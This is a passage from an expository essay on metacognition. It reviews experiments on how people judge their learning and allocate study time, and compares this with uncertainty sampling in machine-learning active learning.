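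Other studies found no effect or an improvement, and a meta-analysis that Double and Birney cite found a small benefit for related pairs and none for unrelated ones. *Making Judgments of Learning Either Enhances or Impairs Memory* reports 17 experiments, and in all of them making judgments widened the gap in recall between related and unrelated pairs. This effect appears with lists like the one Koriat and colleagues used, in which half of the pairs were associated and half were not. But the request for judgments can't fully explain their results, because in an unpublished experiment from 1983, Koriat asked for no judgments during study and people still spent longer on the difficult pairs.

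Wu and Was (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, reversed the usual procedure by asking people for a decision and looking for signs of monitoring behind it. Thirty-nine American students saw 70 Swahili words with their English translations for eight seconds each. After each pair they did a sum, to stop them rehearsing, and then chose "Study Again" or "Next" without being asked how well they knew the word. Those who took longer to decide tended to do better on the final test, which Wu and Was take as a sign that they were trying to recall the translation before choosing. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because careful students might both decide slowly and remember well.

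Two further experiments, with 74 participants each, compared making these decisions with being explicitly told to recall the word. People later remembered words they had chosen not to restudy better than words they had chosen to restudy. Likewise, they remembered words they had retrieved better than words they had failed to retrieve. Explicit retrieval took longer than deciding, and participants reported that they had tried to recall words when making their decisions. Wu and Was conclude that people probably do test themselves without being told to, but less often or less thoroughly than when they are told.

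In these experiments monitoring and control are hard to separate even in principle. The student deciding about *écureuil* tries to recall "squirrel". Starting that attempt is an act of control, how it goes informs her judgment, and the judgment informs her choice. Similarly, a feeling of knowing prompts a memory search, and what the search finds can raise or lower that feeling.

### Does monitoring have to come first?

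If people partly infer their judgments from effort they have already spent, then a definition of metacognition that requires control can't also require monitoring to come before all control. That would exclude a student who learns how hard a word is by struggling with it, which is one of the most common ways to find out. At most, the definition can reasonably require the judgment to come before *some* later processing that it can influence.

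The phrase "control affects monitoring" may also cover cases that involve no metacognitive control. Nelson and Narens define control as a flow from the meta level to the object level. A student's decision to spend more time on a word because it is worth three points fits this definition. If she spends longer on a word only because it is difficult, she may just be carrying out the task, with no control from the meta level. Her judgment would then be based on object-level effort and would be ordinary monitoring. Data-driven study time is evidence of how people monitor, but whether it is also control depends on what makes them stop, a question Koriat and colleagues leave open. The same question applies to a language model that reasons for longer on harder problems, since the length could reflect a decision or only the difficulty.

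A judgment might record past effort and guide nothing afterwards. Suppose the student's flashcard app times her on every card and stores the times in a file that nobody opens. The times would predict her exam results fairly well, because she will tend to forget the words that took longest. They would pass the test of an informative signal if they improved on predictions from the words' general difficulty. People's own judgments do improve on such predictions. By the second round of Koriat and colleagues' fourth experiment, the gamma correlation with recall was 0.69 for students' judgments and 0.39 for other people's ratings of difficulty. But changing a number in the unopened file would change nothing that the app or the student did next, so the file fails the test of causal use. A human judgment that worked in the same way would fail it too.

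Human self-evaluations usually affect later behaviour. Kirk-Johnson et al. (2019), in *Perceiving effort as poor learning*, propose that learners often can't observe directly how much they are learning, so they rely on how well they feel they are learning, and treat effort as a bad sign when they choose how to study. On this account, past effort informs the judgment and the judgment then guides the choice, which meets the requirement that self-evaluation regulate behaviour. The resulting choice is sometimes worse, because a demanding method can also be an effective one.

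The students in Koriat and colleagues' first experiment are a harder case. They judged each pair once and had no chance to restudy, so their judgments regulated nothing, at least during the experiment. It would be strange if they were not exercising metacognition but would have been had someone offered them a second look at the list. Under the causal test in the previous section, they can still count, because the test requires only that changing the judgment would change behaviour in some circumstances. Finn's results suggest that it would have changed what these students chose to restudy. The circumstances need limits, though. Someone could always write a program that opened the flashcard app's file and reordered the cards, so if every imaginable circumstance counted, the unopened file would pass the test too. A defender of the requirement has to count only the uses that a system can already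 make of its own signal.

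## Choosing what to study: study time in people, uncertainty sampling in machine learning

Suppose a student has five minutes to go over a list of French words a second time. She is sure of *échelle*, half remembers *écureuil*, and has no idea what *quincaillerie* ("hardware shop") means. She can work on the word she is furthest from knowing or the one she is closest to learning, and psychologists have disagreed about both what people do and what they should do. Engineers who train classifiers have a similar problem. Labelling examples costs money, so they often pay people to label only the examples for which the model's predictions are least certain.

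### The furthest word or the nearest

John Dunlosky and Christopher Hertzog's 1998 *discrepancy reduction* model extends the norm of study to a whole list. The student gives the most time to the word that falls furthest short of the norm, and stops when it reaches the norm. She should therefore spend most of her five minutes on *quincaillerie*.

Most of the early evidence showed that people spent longer studying harder items. Metcalfe (2002), in *Is Study Time Allocated Selectively to a Region of Proximal Learning?*, describes her 2000 review with Lisa Son of 46 experimental conditions, which found this pattern in 35. In three others, people spent longer on items of medium difficulty. The remaining eight showed no relation, but they involved young children or teenagers with intellectual disabilities, and researchers had attributed the result to poor metacognition. However, nearly all the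 experiments presented items one at a time with no time limit, so spending longer on a hard item didn't reduce the time available for the others.

The rival theory is that people work in a *region of proximal learning*, a name adapted from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development". Metcalfe and Kornell (2005), in *A Region of Proximal Learning model of study time allocation*, divide study into choosing a word and persevering with it. The student drops the words she thinks she knows and studies the rest from easiest to hardest, so she begins with *écureuil*. She then goes by how fast she is learning rather than how much she knows, and stops when she is no longer making progress on the word. She may have learned it, taken in all she can for now and need to come back later, or be getting nowhere. Metcalfe and Kornell compare her to a foraging animal that leaves a patch when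 food starts coming in slowly.

This theory changes how to read the older evidence. If a student already knows eight of ten words, she will restudy the other two, which have the lowest judgments of learning. If she knows none of the ten, she will start with the easiest, which have the highest. She follows the same policy both times, but the correlation between judgments of learning and choice changes sign. Discrepancy reduction predicts a negative correlation, but such a correlation may show only that people skip what they know.

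### Labour in vain

If students studied until the gap closed, as discrepancy reduction holds, they would never stop studying a word they couldn't learn. In 1988, Thomas Nelson and R. Jacob Leonesio told people to study each item until they were sure of recalling everything on the test. Nelson and Narens report that these people later recalled 49%. They may have been overconfident, since a word still in short-term memory seems well learned. Or they may have noticed that further study wasn't helping and stopped despite the instruction. The result fits discrepancy reduction with a faulty judgment and a rule based on the rate of learning equally well.

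Nelson and Leonesio also compared people told to be accurate with people told to be fast. The accurate group spent up to ten seconds more on each item, especially the difficult ones, and gained very little. Nelson and Leonesio called this the "labor in vain" effect.

Metcalfe and Kornell (2003), in *The Dynamics of Learning and Allocation of Study Time to a Region of Proximal Learning*, tested where extra study time helps most by setting the times themselves instead of letting students choose. Twelve Columbia University students, none of them fluent in Spanish, saw English words with their Spanish translations. Easy translations resembled the English, medium ones had a helpful link to another English word, and hard ones had no link that the researchers could think of. In each condition, one kind of word got ten seconds and the other two got one second each. Students recalled 32% of all the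 words when the medium ones got the extra time, 27% when the easy ones did and 25% when the hard ones did. Only the difference between 32% and 25% was statistically reliable. The nine extra seconds helped students remember medium words but made no reliable difference to easy or hard ones.

So the easy words needed about a second of study, and the hard words needed far more than ten. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, students divided their own study time. As the time limit increased, the average time they spent on a hard word rose from 0.71 to 8.61 seconds. Their recall of hard words rose from 1% to 4%, which was not a reliable gain.

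These are very short study times, and a word that people can't learn in nine seconds may be learnable in a minute. De Jonge, Tabbers and colleagues, in *The efficacy of self-paced study in multitrial learning*, had English speakers learn Dutch words over several rounds, with the same total time for each list however they divided it. People who set their own pace did better than those on most of the fixed schedules, and correlations suggested that spending more time on difficult pairs might have helped them. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns the times would give, but it suggests that extra time on hard words is wasted only when total study time is below some threshold.

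### The best way to split the time

A small example shows how the time budget matters. A student has *T* minutes to study two words, one easy and one hard, and wants to recall as many as possible. After *t* minutes of study, the chance of recalling the easy word is 1 − exp(−0.5*t*), and the chance of recalling the hard one is 1 − exp(−0.1*t*).

The next moment of study is worth the slope of each curve, which is 0.5 exp(−0.5*t*) for the easy word and 0.1 exp(−0.1*t*) for the hard one. At the start, the easy word returns 50 percentage points a minute and the hard word returns 10. She should stay with the easy word until its slope has fallen to 0.1:

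0.5 exp(−0.5*t*) = 0.1, so *t* = 2 ln 5 ≈ 3.2 minutes.

With less than 3.2 minutes in all, she should never look at the hard word. With more, she should divide the time so that the two slopes end up equal. If *T* = 20 and she gives the easy word *t*,

0.5 exp(−0.5*t*) = 0.1 exp(−0.1(20 − *t*)), so *t* = (ln 5 + 2)/0.6 ≈ 6.0,

which leaves 14 minutes for the hard word. Of each minute she has beyond the first 3.2, ten seconds should go to the easy word and fifty to the hard one.

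A student who followed discrepancy reduction would always work on whichever word she knew less well, and would keep the two level.

| Time | Plan | Easy word | Hard word | Chance of recalling each | Words recalled on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 min | Best for total recall | 3.0 min | 0 min | 78%, 0% | 0.78 |
| 3 min | Keep the words level | 0.5 min | 2.5 min | 22%, 22% | 0.44 |
| 20 min | Best for total recall | 6.0 min | 14.0 min | 95%, 75% | 1.70 |
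| 20 min | Keep the words level | 3.3 min | 16.7 min | 81%, 81% | 1.62 |

Working on the largest gap lowers her score by almost half when time is short, but by very little when time is plentiful. *Metacognitive aspects of memory* points out that giving difficult items the most time makes sense for someone who wants to know everything equally well. If her teacher marked only the worse of the two answers, the best plan would be to learn both words equally well.

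She could find the best split without solving equations by leaving each word when her rate of learning falls to some fixed value, about 11 points a minute if she has three minutes and about 2.5 if she has twenty. This is close to the stopping rule in Metcalfe and Kornell's 2005 model, in which people accept a slower rate of learning when they have more time. But she has to know the rates, and she can't get them from judging how well she knows a word. She might be as sure that she doesn't yet know *écureuil* as that she doesn't yet know *quincaillerie*, and still expect to learn one of them much sooner.

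The example assumes that each second of study adds less than the one before. Metcalfe and Kornell's measurements roughly fit this assumption for easy and medium words. Easy words showed a steep early gain that soon levelled off, while medium words showed a smaller gain that lasted longer. If a student made no progress on a hard word for ten minutes and then suddenly learned it, the best choice would be either to skip the word or to study it until it was learned.

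### Five seconds, fifteen seconds, a minute

Discrepancy reduction predicts that people will favour the hardest items however little time they have, while the region of proximal learning predicts that they will switch to easier ones as time runs short. Son and Metcalfe found this switch in 2000, but only under extreme time pressure and with long texts such as pages of biography or Elizabethan sonnets. With haiku, people favoured the difficult ones. Long texts take time just to read, and people had also spent longer on the texts that interested them, so difficulty may not explain the switch.

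Metcalfe's 2002 experiments are the clearest test. Twelve students with little Spanish saw three English words at a time, one easy, one medium and one hard, and clicked on a word to see its translation. They had 5 seconds, 15 seconds or up to a minute per set, and could divide the time as they liked. With 5 seconds, they spent longer on the easy word than on the hard one. With 15 seconds there was no reliable difference, and with up to a minute they spent longer on the hard word. Discrepancy reduction does not predict this pattern, which matches the two-word example.

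Reading order alone does not seem to explain this result. The easy word was always on the left and the hard word on the right, so students who read from left to right and ran out of time would have produced the same result. But nine fluent Spanish speakers who saw the same layout favoured the medium and hard words even when they had only 5 seconds. Among eleven-year-olds, the difference was similar. With a 5-second limit, those with no Spanish spent more time on the easy words than on the hard ones, while fluent speakers chose more difficult ones. This also casts doubt on the old view that children who don't concentrate on the hardest items lack metacognition, since the items nearest to a young child's knowledge may be the easy ones.

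It is less clear that the students were monitoring their own learning. Metcalfe told them which words were easy and which were hard, so they could have chosen by position without assessing their memory of any particular word. The fluent speakers must have used some other information, but it could have been just a general belief that they were good at Spanish. Eight other students, who had claimed to be experts and then scored under 30%, divided their time as the real experts did and remembered as little as the novices. Their choices followed what they believed about their knowledge, even though the belief was wrong.

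When Metcalfe gave students several rounds with the same words, they moved back to easier words in the second round, although the theory suggests they should have moved on to harder ones. She thinks the test after the first round may have shown them how poorly they had learned the easy words. That is plausible, but she proposed it after seeing the result.

### Studying what counts

Both theories say that people choose what to study mainly by its difficulty. Students often have better reasons for their choices, such as a teacher's hint about what will be on the exam. Ariel, Dunlosky and Bailey (2009), in *Agenda-Based Regulation of Study-Time Allocation*, propose that people plan how to reach their goal in the time they have, and choose items that fit the plan. Someone in a hurry might plan to study the easiest words she doesn't know, and someone else whatever is worth most.

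To compare how goals and difficulty affect study choices, Ariel and colleagues gave 60 students 30 pairs of English words. Half were concrete and easy to learn, such as "book" and "hammer", and half were abstract and difficult, such as "liberty" and "velocity". One group was told that each easy pair had a 90% chance of being on the test and each difficult pair a 30% chance. A second group was told the reverse, and a third was told 30% for every pair. After studying the pairs and taking a first test, the students chose 15 to study again.

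Among the pairs they had failed to recall, the students mostly chose to study those likely to be on the test, whether easy or difficult, and spent longer on them. Students whose easy pairs were likely to be tested spent 5.8 seconds on each easy pair and 4.3 on each difficult one. Those whose difficult pairs were likely to be tested spent 3.7 seconds on each easy pair and 6.2 on each difficult one. The extra time helped, as recall of difficult pairs rose by 26 percentage points between the two tests in this group and by 14 in the other.

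Ariel and colleagues found similar results when they offered one or five points for each pair, and when they labelled every pair "easy" or "difficult" on the screen so that nobody could overlook the difference. The effect of points could still fit discrepancy reduction if students want to know a five-point pair better than a one-point pair, which makes the gap larger. Dunlosky and Thiede, in *What makes people study more?*, had already argued that people raise or lower the norm of study to suit the task. Ariel and colleagues responded by presenting the pairs for selection one at a time instead of all together. The points still appeared above each pair, so the norm should have been the same, but the students' preference for valuable pairs became weaker, as Ariel and colleagues expected if people have to keep a plan in mind while they choose.

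The agenda theory is more general than the other two, but almost any pattern of study could follow from some plan, so the theory is testable only through predictions like the one about presentation. It still involves monitoring, because Ariel and colleagues assume that people check whether they already know an item before they consult the plan.

If the hard word in the two-word example is worth five times as many points as the easy one, studying it initially earns 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 points a minute, the same as studying the easy word. The best use of three minutes is then half a minute on the easy word and two and a half on the hard one, the same split that keeps the words level. Someone who saw only the study times could not tell whether the student was reducing a discrepancy or trying to earn points.

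In *On the effectiveness of self-paced learning*, Tullis and Benjamin (2011) found that people who controlled their own study time later recognised more words than people who had no control, even with the same total time. An older experiment, which Metcalfe and Kornell describe, suggests that people could choose what to study more effectively. Around 1972, Richard Atkinson wrote a program that estimated whether each German word was learned, unlearned or in between for each student. Compared with students whose words the program picked at random, students who chose their own words did 53% better, and students given the in-between words did 108% better. Atkinson had told the students who chose their own words to work on ones they didn't know, which may have stopped them from favouring the ones they nearly knew. In the most successful condition, the program chose the words without using the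 student's own judgment of her memory.

### Uncertainty sampling

In *active learning*, a program selects the examples that a machine learning model will learn from. Suppose a company has 10,000 customer emails and wants a classifier that finds the complaints. It can afford to have people label 1,000 of them.

1. A person labels 100 emails chosen at random, and the engineers train a classifier on them.
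2. The classifier assigns each of the other 9,900 emails a probability of being a complaint.
3. A program ranks these emails by how unsure the classifier is, and a person labels the 50 most uncertain.
4. The engineers retrain the classifier on all 150 labelled emails and go back to step 2. They stop when they have used up their 1,000 labels, after 18 rounds.

David Lewis and William Gale (1994) introduced this method as *uncertainty sampling* in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They reported that, in sorting news stories, it cut the number of labels needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to 500.

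Engineers commonly measure uncertainty in one of three ways. Let *p*₁ be the probability of the most likely class and *p*₂ that of the second most likely. *Least confidence* is 1 − *p*₁, and the program selects the email with the highest value. The *margin* is *p*₁ − *p*₂, and the program selects the email with the lowest. *Entropy* is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, the same quantity that Conant and Ashby used for outcomes, and the program selects the email with the highest. Here are the three measures for emails whose probability of being a complaint is 0.95, 0.70 and 0.52.

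| Probability of complaint | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

All three rules select the email at 0.52. With two classes they always make the same choice, because each depends only on how far the probability is from one half. With more classes their choices can differ. Suppose the classifier also has to recognise orders and questions, and gives one email probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and another 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The margin rule selects the first email because it has the smaller margin (0.01 against 0.10). The other two rules select the second because it has the higher entropy (1.57 bits against 1.07) and the lower top probability.

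Uncertainty sampling can greatly reduce the number of labels needed because some labels rule out many more possibilities than others. Suppose 1,000 emails are ordered by angriness, and every email beyond some unknown point is a complaint. Labelling the middle email shows which half contains that point, and labelling the middle email of that half narrows it down to a quarter. Seven labels narrow it down to about eight emails, which would take about 250 labels on average if the emails were chosen at random. Real emails don't lie on a line and people label some of them wrongly, so the reduction is usually far smaller.

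### Labels that teach nothing

An email can have a probability near one half for two reasons. The classifier may have seen too few emails of that kind, in which case a label will help, or the email may be ambiguous. "Wonderful service, as always" could be sincere or sarcastic, and if two people would label it differently, more labels won't move the probability far from one half. Uncertainty sampling treats both cases alike, so if 500 of the company's emails are ambiguous, it could use half the available labels on them, and those labels would barely improve the classifier.

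This is labour in vain for much the same reason as in people. Distance from the goal is easy to measure, so the program chooses whatever is furthest away, whether or not effort will bring it closer. Siddharth Karamcheti, Ranjay Krishna and colleagues (2021) found this in practice in *Mind Your Outliers!*. They tested a range of active learning methods on answering questions about images, using five models and four datasets, and the methods did no better than choosing examples at random. The methods favoured groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as those that required reading text in the picture or knowing facts from outside it. Active learning worked much better when the pool contained fewer such questions.

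A classifier can also be confident and wrong. If the first 100 emails contain no complaints in Portuguese, it may give every Portuguese complaint a probability of 0.05, and the program will then leave them at the bottom of the list. The Haifa students who were confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia had the same problem, and their confidence would lead them to skip that question when choosing what to revise. The remedy in people is more accurate monitoring. Koriat et al. (2014) cite evidence that manipulations that improve monitoring lead to better use of study time and higher recall.

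Engineers can partly deal with ambiguous examples by training several classifiers and comparing them. Suppose two classifiers both give an email a probability of 0.5. The entropy of their average is 1 bit and the average of their entropies is also 1 bit, so the difference is zero. If one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9, the entropy of their average is still 1 bit, but each has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the difference is 0.53 bits. Each classifier is fairly sure but they disagree, which suggests that a label would be informative. Ranking by this difference would put the sarcastic email last. The difference is a rough estimate of learnability, which plain uncertainty sampling leaves out, but it misses errors that all the classifiers share.

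With a language model, a user can often put a few labelled examples into the prompt instead of retraining the model, and then has to choose which ones to include. Katerina Margatina, Timo Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, compared ways of choosing them on 24 tasks. Examples that resembled the question worked best, and uncertainty sampling did poorly. This isn't surprising, since examples in a prompt mostly show the model what the task is, and borderline cases do that badly. Julia Romberg, Christopher Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Have LLMs Made Active Learning Obsolete?*, surveyed people who work on language processing. The respondents expected active learning to stay relevant, but a persistent worry was that they couldn't be sure in advance it would save money. These are opinions rather than measurements,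 but the worry makes sense for a method whose success depends on how many unlearnable examples are in the pool.

### The student and the classifier

The student with her five minutes and the company with its 1,000 labels both spend a limited budget according to an assessment of what the learner doesn't yet know. If Metcalfe and Kornell are right, the student also estimates how fast she could learn each word, and she can give up on *quincaillerie* for the day. The company's program selects examples only by how unsure the classifier is now. The student can decide that she needs only a pass, whereas the engineers decide the classifier's purpose in advance. She also chooses what to study herself, while a separate program chooses for the classifier, which would produce the same probabilities even if nobody ranked them.

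The four tests apply to both.

| Test | Student choosing words | Uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Informative signal | Usually passes, but not when someone else labels the words easy or hard | Usually passes, but fails on examples unlike the training data |
| Causal use | Passes, on the evidence of experiments that shift judgments alone | Passes by construction |
| Effect on processing | Passes: her choice changes what she studies | Passes: the ranking changes what the classifier trains on |
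| Responsiveness to stakes | Passes: time limits, points and likely exam questions all change her choices | Fails unless an engineer rewrites the rule |

It is much easier to show that a self-evaluation affects what gets chosen in the classifier than in a person. An engineer can change one email's score from 0.52 to 0.95, leaving the email and the classifier unchanged, and watch the email drop out of the labelling queue. Nobody can change a student's judgment of learning so cleanly. But the engineer's test shows that monitoring and control are coupled in the whole system of classifier, program and human labeller, which leaves open whether the control belongs to the classifier. A similar question arises for Atkinson's students, who learned most when a program chose what they studied.

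Uncertainty sampling also does more than filter outputs, because the classifier's uncertainty about one email changes the data it trains on next, and so how it handles thousands of others. In this respect it is more like the student who goes back to her cards than the one who crosses out doubtful answers in the exam.

The clearest difference is that people adjust their choices to the time available and the stakes, while the program does not. People given 5 seconds choose different words from people given a minute, but the program puts the same email at the top whether 50 labels remain or 900. The ranking also doesn't depend on what mistakes cost. Suppose that missing a complaint costs the company ten times as much as a false alarm. The company should then treat an email as a complaint whenever 10*p* > 1 − *p*, which means whenever the probability exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. The emails most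 worth labelling are now those near 0.09, where the company doesn't know what to do, but the program will keep selecting those near 0.5. An engineer has to notice this and change a line of code, whereas Ariel and colleagues' students changed what they studied as soon as they saw the points.

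## When people judge their knowledge well but use the judgment badly

A student who changes what she studies when the exam gets closer may still be choosing badly. Suppose she accurately judges how well she knows each flashcard. She gives herself a 50% chance of remembering *écureuil*, and she does remember half of the words she rated that way. If she still fails the exam, at least three things could have gone wrong.

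| Failure | What the student does | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| No causal link | Puts cards aside in the order they come, however sure she is of them | Consulting her judgment at all |
| Badly placed threshold | Puts a card aside once she is 50% sure, when she needs to be 80% sure to pass | Moving the threshold |
| Ineffective strategy | Goes back to every doubtful card, but only rereads it | A better way of studying |

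Her mark doesn't show which of these problems she has, and neither does the score of a language model that states its confidence accurately but gains nothing by it. An experimenter can find out by changing her confidence and her threshold. If making her more or less sure doesn't change which cards she picks, her confidence isn't linked to her choices. If a stricter threshold raises her mark, the threshold was wrong. If her mark stays low at every threshold, the strategy is at fault.

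### Putting cards aside too soon

Many students who use flashcards put aside the ones they think they know. Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Optimizing self-regulated study*, tested whether this helps. Sixty Columbia students studied two sets of 20 English–Swahili word pairs on computerized flashcards, with ten minutes for each set. They had to keep going through all 20 cards in one set but could remove cards from the other. They removed about 14 on average and did worse on that set, whether the test came immediately or a week later.

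Poor monitoring doesn't explain this. In a second experiment, with 112 students at UCLA, about half the students estimated their chance of remembering each pair as they removed it. Their estimates averaged 51%, and they later recalled 56% of those pairs. The gamma correlation between estimates and recall was 0.59, although only 27 students' answers varied enough to calculate it.

Removing cards still didn't help. The 79% of students who said they had removed words they knew or found easy scored 62% on both sets. The rest, who had removed the hard words or a mixture, scored 52% on the set with removal and 70% on the set without. These students seem to have thought they didn't have time to learn the hard words when they did, so they misjudged how fast they would learn rather than how much they knew.

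The average estimate of 51% is odd. If students were removing words they knew, most estimates should have been near 100%, but 0% and 100% were the least common ratings. Kornell and Bjork suggest that students removed a word because they knew it at that moment, even if they doubted that they would know it later. If so, they based their choice on a different judgment from the judgment of learning that the experiment recorded. Students rated only the words they removed, so the experiment can't show how closely their choices followed their ratings.

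Students may also set the threshold too low. In a third experiment, three quarters of the cards they discarded were ones they had recalled correctly at most once. They later remembered 19% of the words they had discarded without ever recalling them, 62% of those they had recalled once and 88% of those they had recalled twice. This seems to favour waiting for a second success, but the words that people recall twice are probably also easier. The fourth experiment dealt with this by having the computer apply the rule for some students.

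| Who removed the cards | Students | Score when cards could go | Score when all cards stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 14 | 65% | 67% |
| The computer, after one correct answer | 8 | 21% | 44% |
| The computer, after two correct answers | 16 | 50% | 56% |

Only the difference in the middle row was reliable. Waiting for two correct answers reduced the loss but did not produce a gain, so the threshold was probably not the main problem. This is the clearest human case of people judging their knowledge well but using an ineffective strategy. The groups are too small and too different to compare, partly because the analysis left out 19 students who ran out of cards. Scores when all the cards stayed ranged from 44% to 67%, though the procedure was the same for everyone.

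Dropping words after recalling them is ineffective because recalling a word also strengthens memory for it. Kornell and Bjork cite experiments by Karpicke and Roediger in which a computer dropped words that people had answered correctly. Dropping the words from further study made almost no difference, but dropping them from further tests greatly reduced long-term memory. Students tend to see a test as a way to check their memory, so testing themselves on a word they have just recalled seems pointless. Jeffrey Karpicke reported in 2009 that learners who controlled their own study often avoided testing themselves. These learners miss practice and also information about what they know, since judgments of learning are more accurate when people can test themselves, as Kornell and Son (2009) point out.

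### Honouring and overriding people's choices

In other experiments, people do benefit from choosing what to study. Kornell and Metcalfe, in *Study Efficacy and the Region of Proximal Learning Framework* (2006), had people study word pairs and pick half to study again. The experimenters honoured some of these choices and overrode others by presenting the pairs people had not picked. People learned more when the experimenters honoured their choices.

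Their choices also fitted the region of proximal learning, as Kornell and Bjork report. People skipped the pairs they knew and, among those they had failed to recall, picked the easiest. But these choices were compared with a weak alternative. Overriding someone's choice meant she studied the half of the list that she thought needed less work, whereas the flashcard students were compared with a schedule that covered every word and kept testing them on the ones they knew.

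The two experiments also gave people different decisions to make. Kornell and Metcalfe's participants all restudied half the list, so none of them could stop early. The flashcard students could, and 26 of the 60 in the first experiment removed every card and then faced a blank screen until the ten minutes were up. One student in the research said she didn't think more study would help. Without those 26, the loss from removing cards fell to three percentage points and was no longer reliable. People may therefore be fairly good at choosing what to study when the amount of study is fixed, and worse at deciding when to stop. The experiments used different materials, though, so this needs a direct test.

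There is some similar evidence from navigation. *When to look at maps in navigation* (Dai, Thomas and Taylor, 2018) describes an unpublished dissertation by McGahan in which people explored a virtual environment. Their memory for landmarks improved when they could switch between a street-level view and a map whenever they wanted, but not when they were made to switch once. Free switching did not add to their total study time. However, these were separate experiments, and people who were free to switch may have done so more than once.

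### Children who keep wrong answers

On the usual account, children learn to monitor their memory before they learn to act on what they find. Bayard, van Loon and colleagues (2021), in *Developmental Improvements and Persisting Difficulties in Children's Metacognitive Monitoring and Control Skills*, tested 305 Swiss children, 140 in second grade (about seven and a half years old) and 165 in fourth grade (about nine and a half). Most took part again a year later.

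The children saw Japanese characters paired with pictures. For each character, they rated on a seven-point thermometer how sure they were that they would find its picture later, and then they chose which characters they would like to restudy. In the test, they picked one of four pictures, rated their confidence, and decided whether to keep or withdraw each answer. They earned one point for each right answer they kept and lost three for each wrong answer they kept.

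Under these rules, a child should keep an answer only if her probability *p* of being right satisfies *p* > 3(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.75. The averages that Bayard and colleagues report are enough to estimate how much the children gained or lost through their decisions.

| | Second grade | The same children a year later | Fourth grade | The same children a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 45% | 62% | 55% | 68% |
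| Right answers kept | 63% | 71% | 67% | 71% |
| Wrong answers kept | 48% | 30% | 33% | 22% |
| Points per 100 answers (approximate) | −50 | +10 | −9 | +28 |
| Points if they had kept everything | −120 | −51 | −81 | −27 |

Withdrawing answers helped every group a great deal, but in the first year both age groups kept so many wrong answers that they would have done better to withdraw everything and score zero. This looks like a badly placed threshold for keeping answers, though Bayard and colleagues attribute it to overoptimistic monitoring. In the second year the children still rated their wrong answers 4.5 out of 7 on average, against 5.3 for their right ones. An optimistic child with a sensible threshold will keep the same answers as a realistic child with a lax one. To tell them apart we would need probabilities, which ratings on a seven-point thermometer don't provide.

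The children's judgments were linked to their choices in both age groups, but less strongly in the younger one. The gamma correlation between confidence and the decision to keep an answer averaged 0.60 for the younger children and 0.74 for the older ones. For judgments of learning and restudy choices, it was 0.44 and 0.60, respectively. Restudy choices followed the children's judgments more closely than they did what the children turned out to know. The children didn't restudy anything, so the experiment can't show whether those choices would have helped.

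Monitoring and control also improved separately. Over the year, the children's judgments of learning became no better at predicting which words they would recognise, but their restudy choices followed those judgments more closely. To check for practice effects, the researchers also tested 144 children who had not done the task before. They concluded that confidence judgments had improved mainly because the children were older, whereas decisions to keep or withdraw answers seemed to have improved because the task was familiar. The evidence suggests that monitoring and control improve for different reasons, and it doesn't support a simple order in which monitoring matures and control then catches up.

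### Patients whose answers follow their confidence less closely

The closest human evidence for a missing link between monitoring and control comes from patients with schizophrenia. Danion and colleagues reported in 2001 that when patients could volunteer or withhold answers, their decisions followed their confidence less closely than healthy people's did. Koren and colleagues have also studied patients this way. If patients give answers they doubt and withhold answers they trust, accurate monitoring will help them less.

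A weaker correlation can have several causes, however. A patient's ratings may be a noisier measure of how sure he feels, so his decisions could follow the feeling closely but the ratings only loosely. His threshold may also drift. Suppose he answers one question with 60% confidence when his threshold is 50%, and withholds another answer with 60% confidence when his threshold has risen to 70%. He used his confidence to decide both times, but his ratings would not predict which answer he gave. The link between monitoring and control is impaired only if the correlation is weaker because confidence has less influence on his decisions.

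Even a weak link between people's judgments and their behaviour counts as some control. To show that someone monitors with no control at all, a researcher would have to change how sure that person was and find no change in any decision the person could already base on confidence. None of these studies did this. They show that people can judge their knowledge well but use the judgment poorly, and that one ability can improve without the other, which is good evidence that the two are separable. They don't show that any of these learners, children or patients is like Nelson and Narens's spy, who has information but no influence.

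### Choosing a strategy without noticing

The opposite case would be regulation without monitoring. In *The Unconscious Feeling of Knowing*, Spehn and Reder (2000) cite Reder's 1987 experiment to support her view of unconscious strategy choice. People read stories and then judged whether statements about them were plausible. They could search their memory for the statement itself or reason from what they remembered of the story. For one group, 80% of the plausible statements had appeared in the story, so searching usually worked. For the other group, 20% had.

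The groups' response times began to differ, which suggested that the first group was searching memory first more often. In the last four stories the rate was 50% for everyone, and the response times became similar again. Yet people reported no awareness of the rates, changes in them or the strategies they were using. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Implicit vs. Explicit (or unconscious vs. conscious) Strategy Adaptivity*, they assumed that they always tried to search for the answer first. In 1996, Reder and Christian Schunn concluded that implicit learning and memory govern the choice of strategy.

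This experiment may not involve monitoring in any interesting sense. People may have learned that searching is useful, much as a rat learns which lever delivers food, without assessing their memory for any particular statement. A second experiment is harder to explain that way.

Someone who sees 17 × 13 can try to recall the answer or work it out, and Spehn and Reder argue that people decide which to do in under a second. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, had people make this choice repeatedly for problems such as 34 × 27. For some problems, people could go on to answer the problem or study its answer only two of every seven times they saw it. Those problems became familiar, but their answers stayed poorly learned. How often people chose to recall depended on how often they had seen the problem, whereas their speed and accuracy depended on how often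 they had seen the answer.

This experiment meets the test of causal use better than most experiments on confidence, because it changed the signal (familiarity) separately from the memory that the signal is meant to indicate. It also meets the test of an effect on processing, since the choice determines whether a person searches memory or calculates. Familiarity was misleading for the special problems, but it is usually a good guide outside the laboratory, because people tend to know the answers to problems they have seen often.

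Whether this counts as monitoring depends partly on whether monitoring must be conscious. Koriat takes the feeling of knowing to be conscious, but Spehn and Reder think that most such feelings never reach awareness, and that people notice them mainly when an answer is on the tip of the tongue. They take no position on whether metacognition must be conscious by definition. If it must, they say, their cases belong to a larger class of control processes that includes metacognition.

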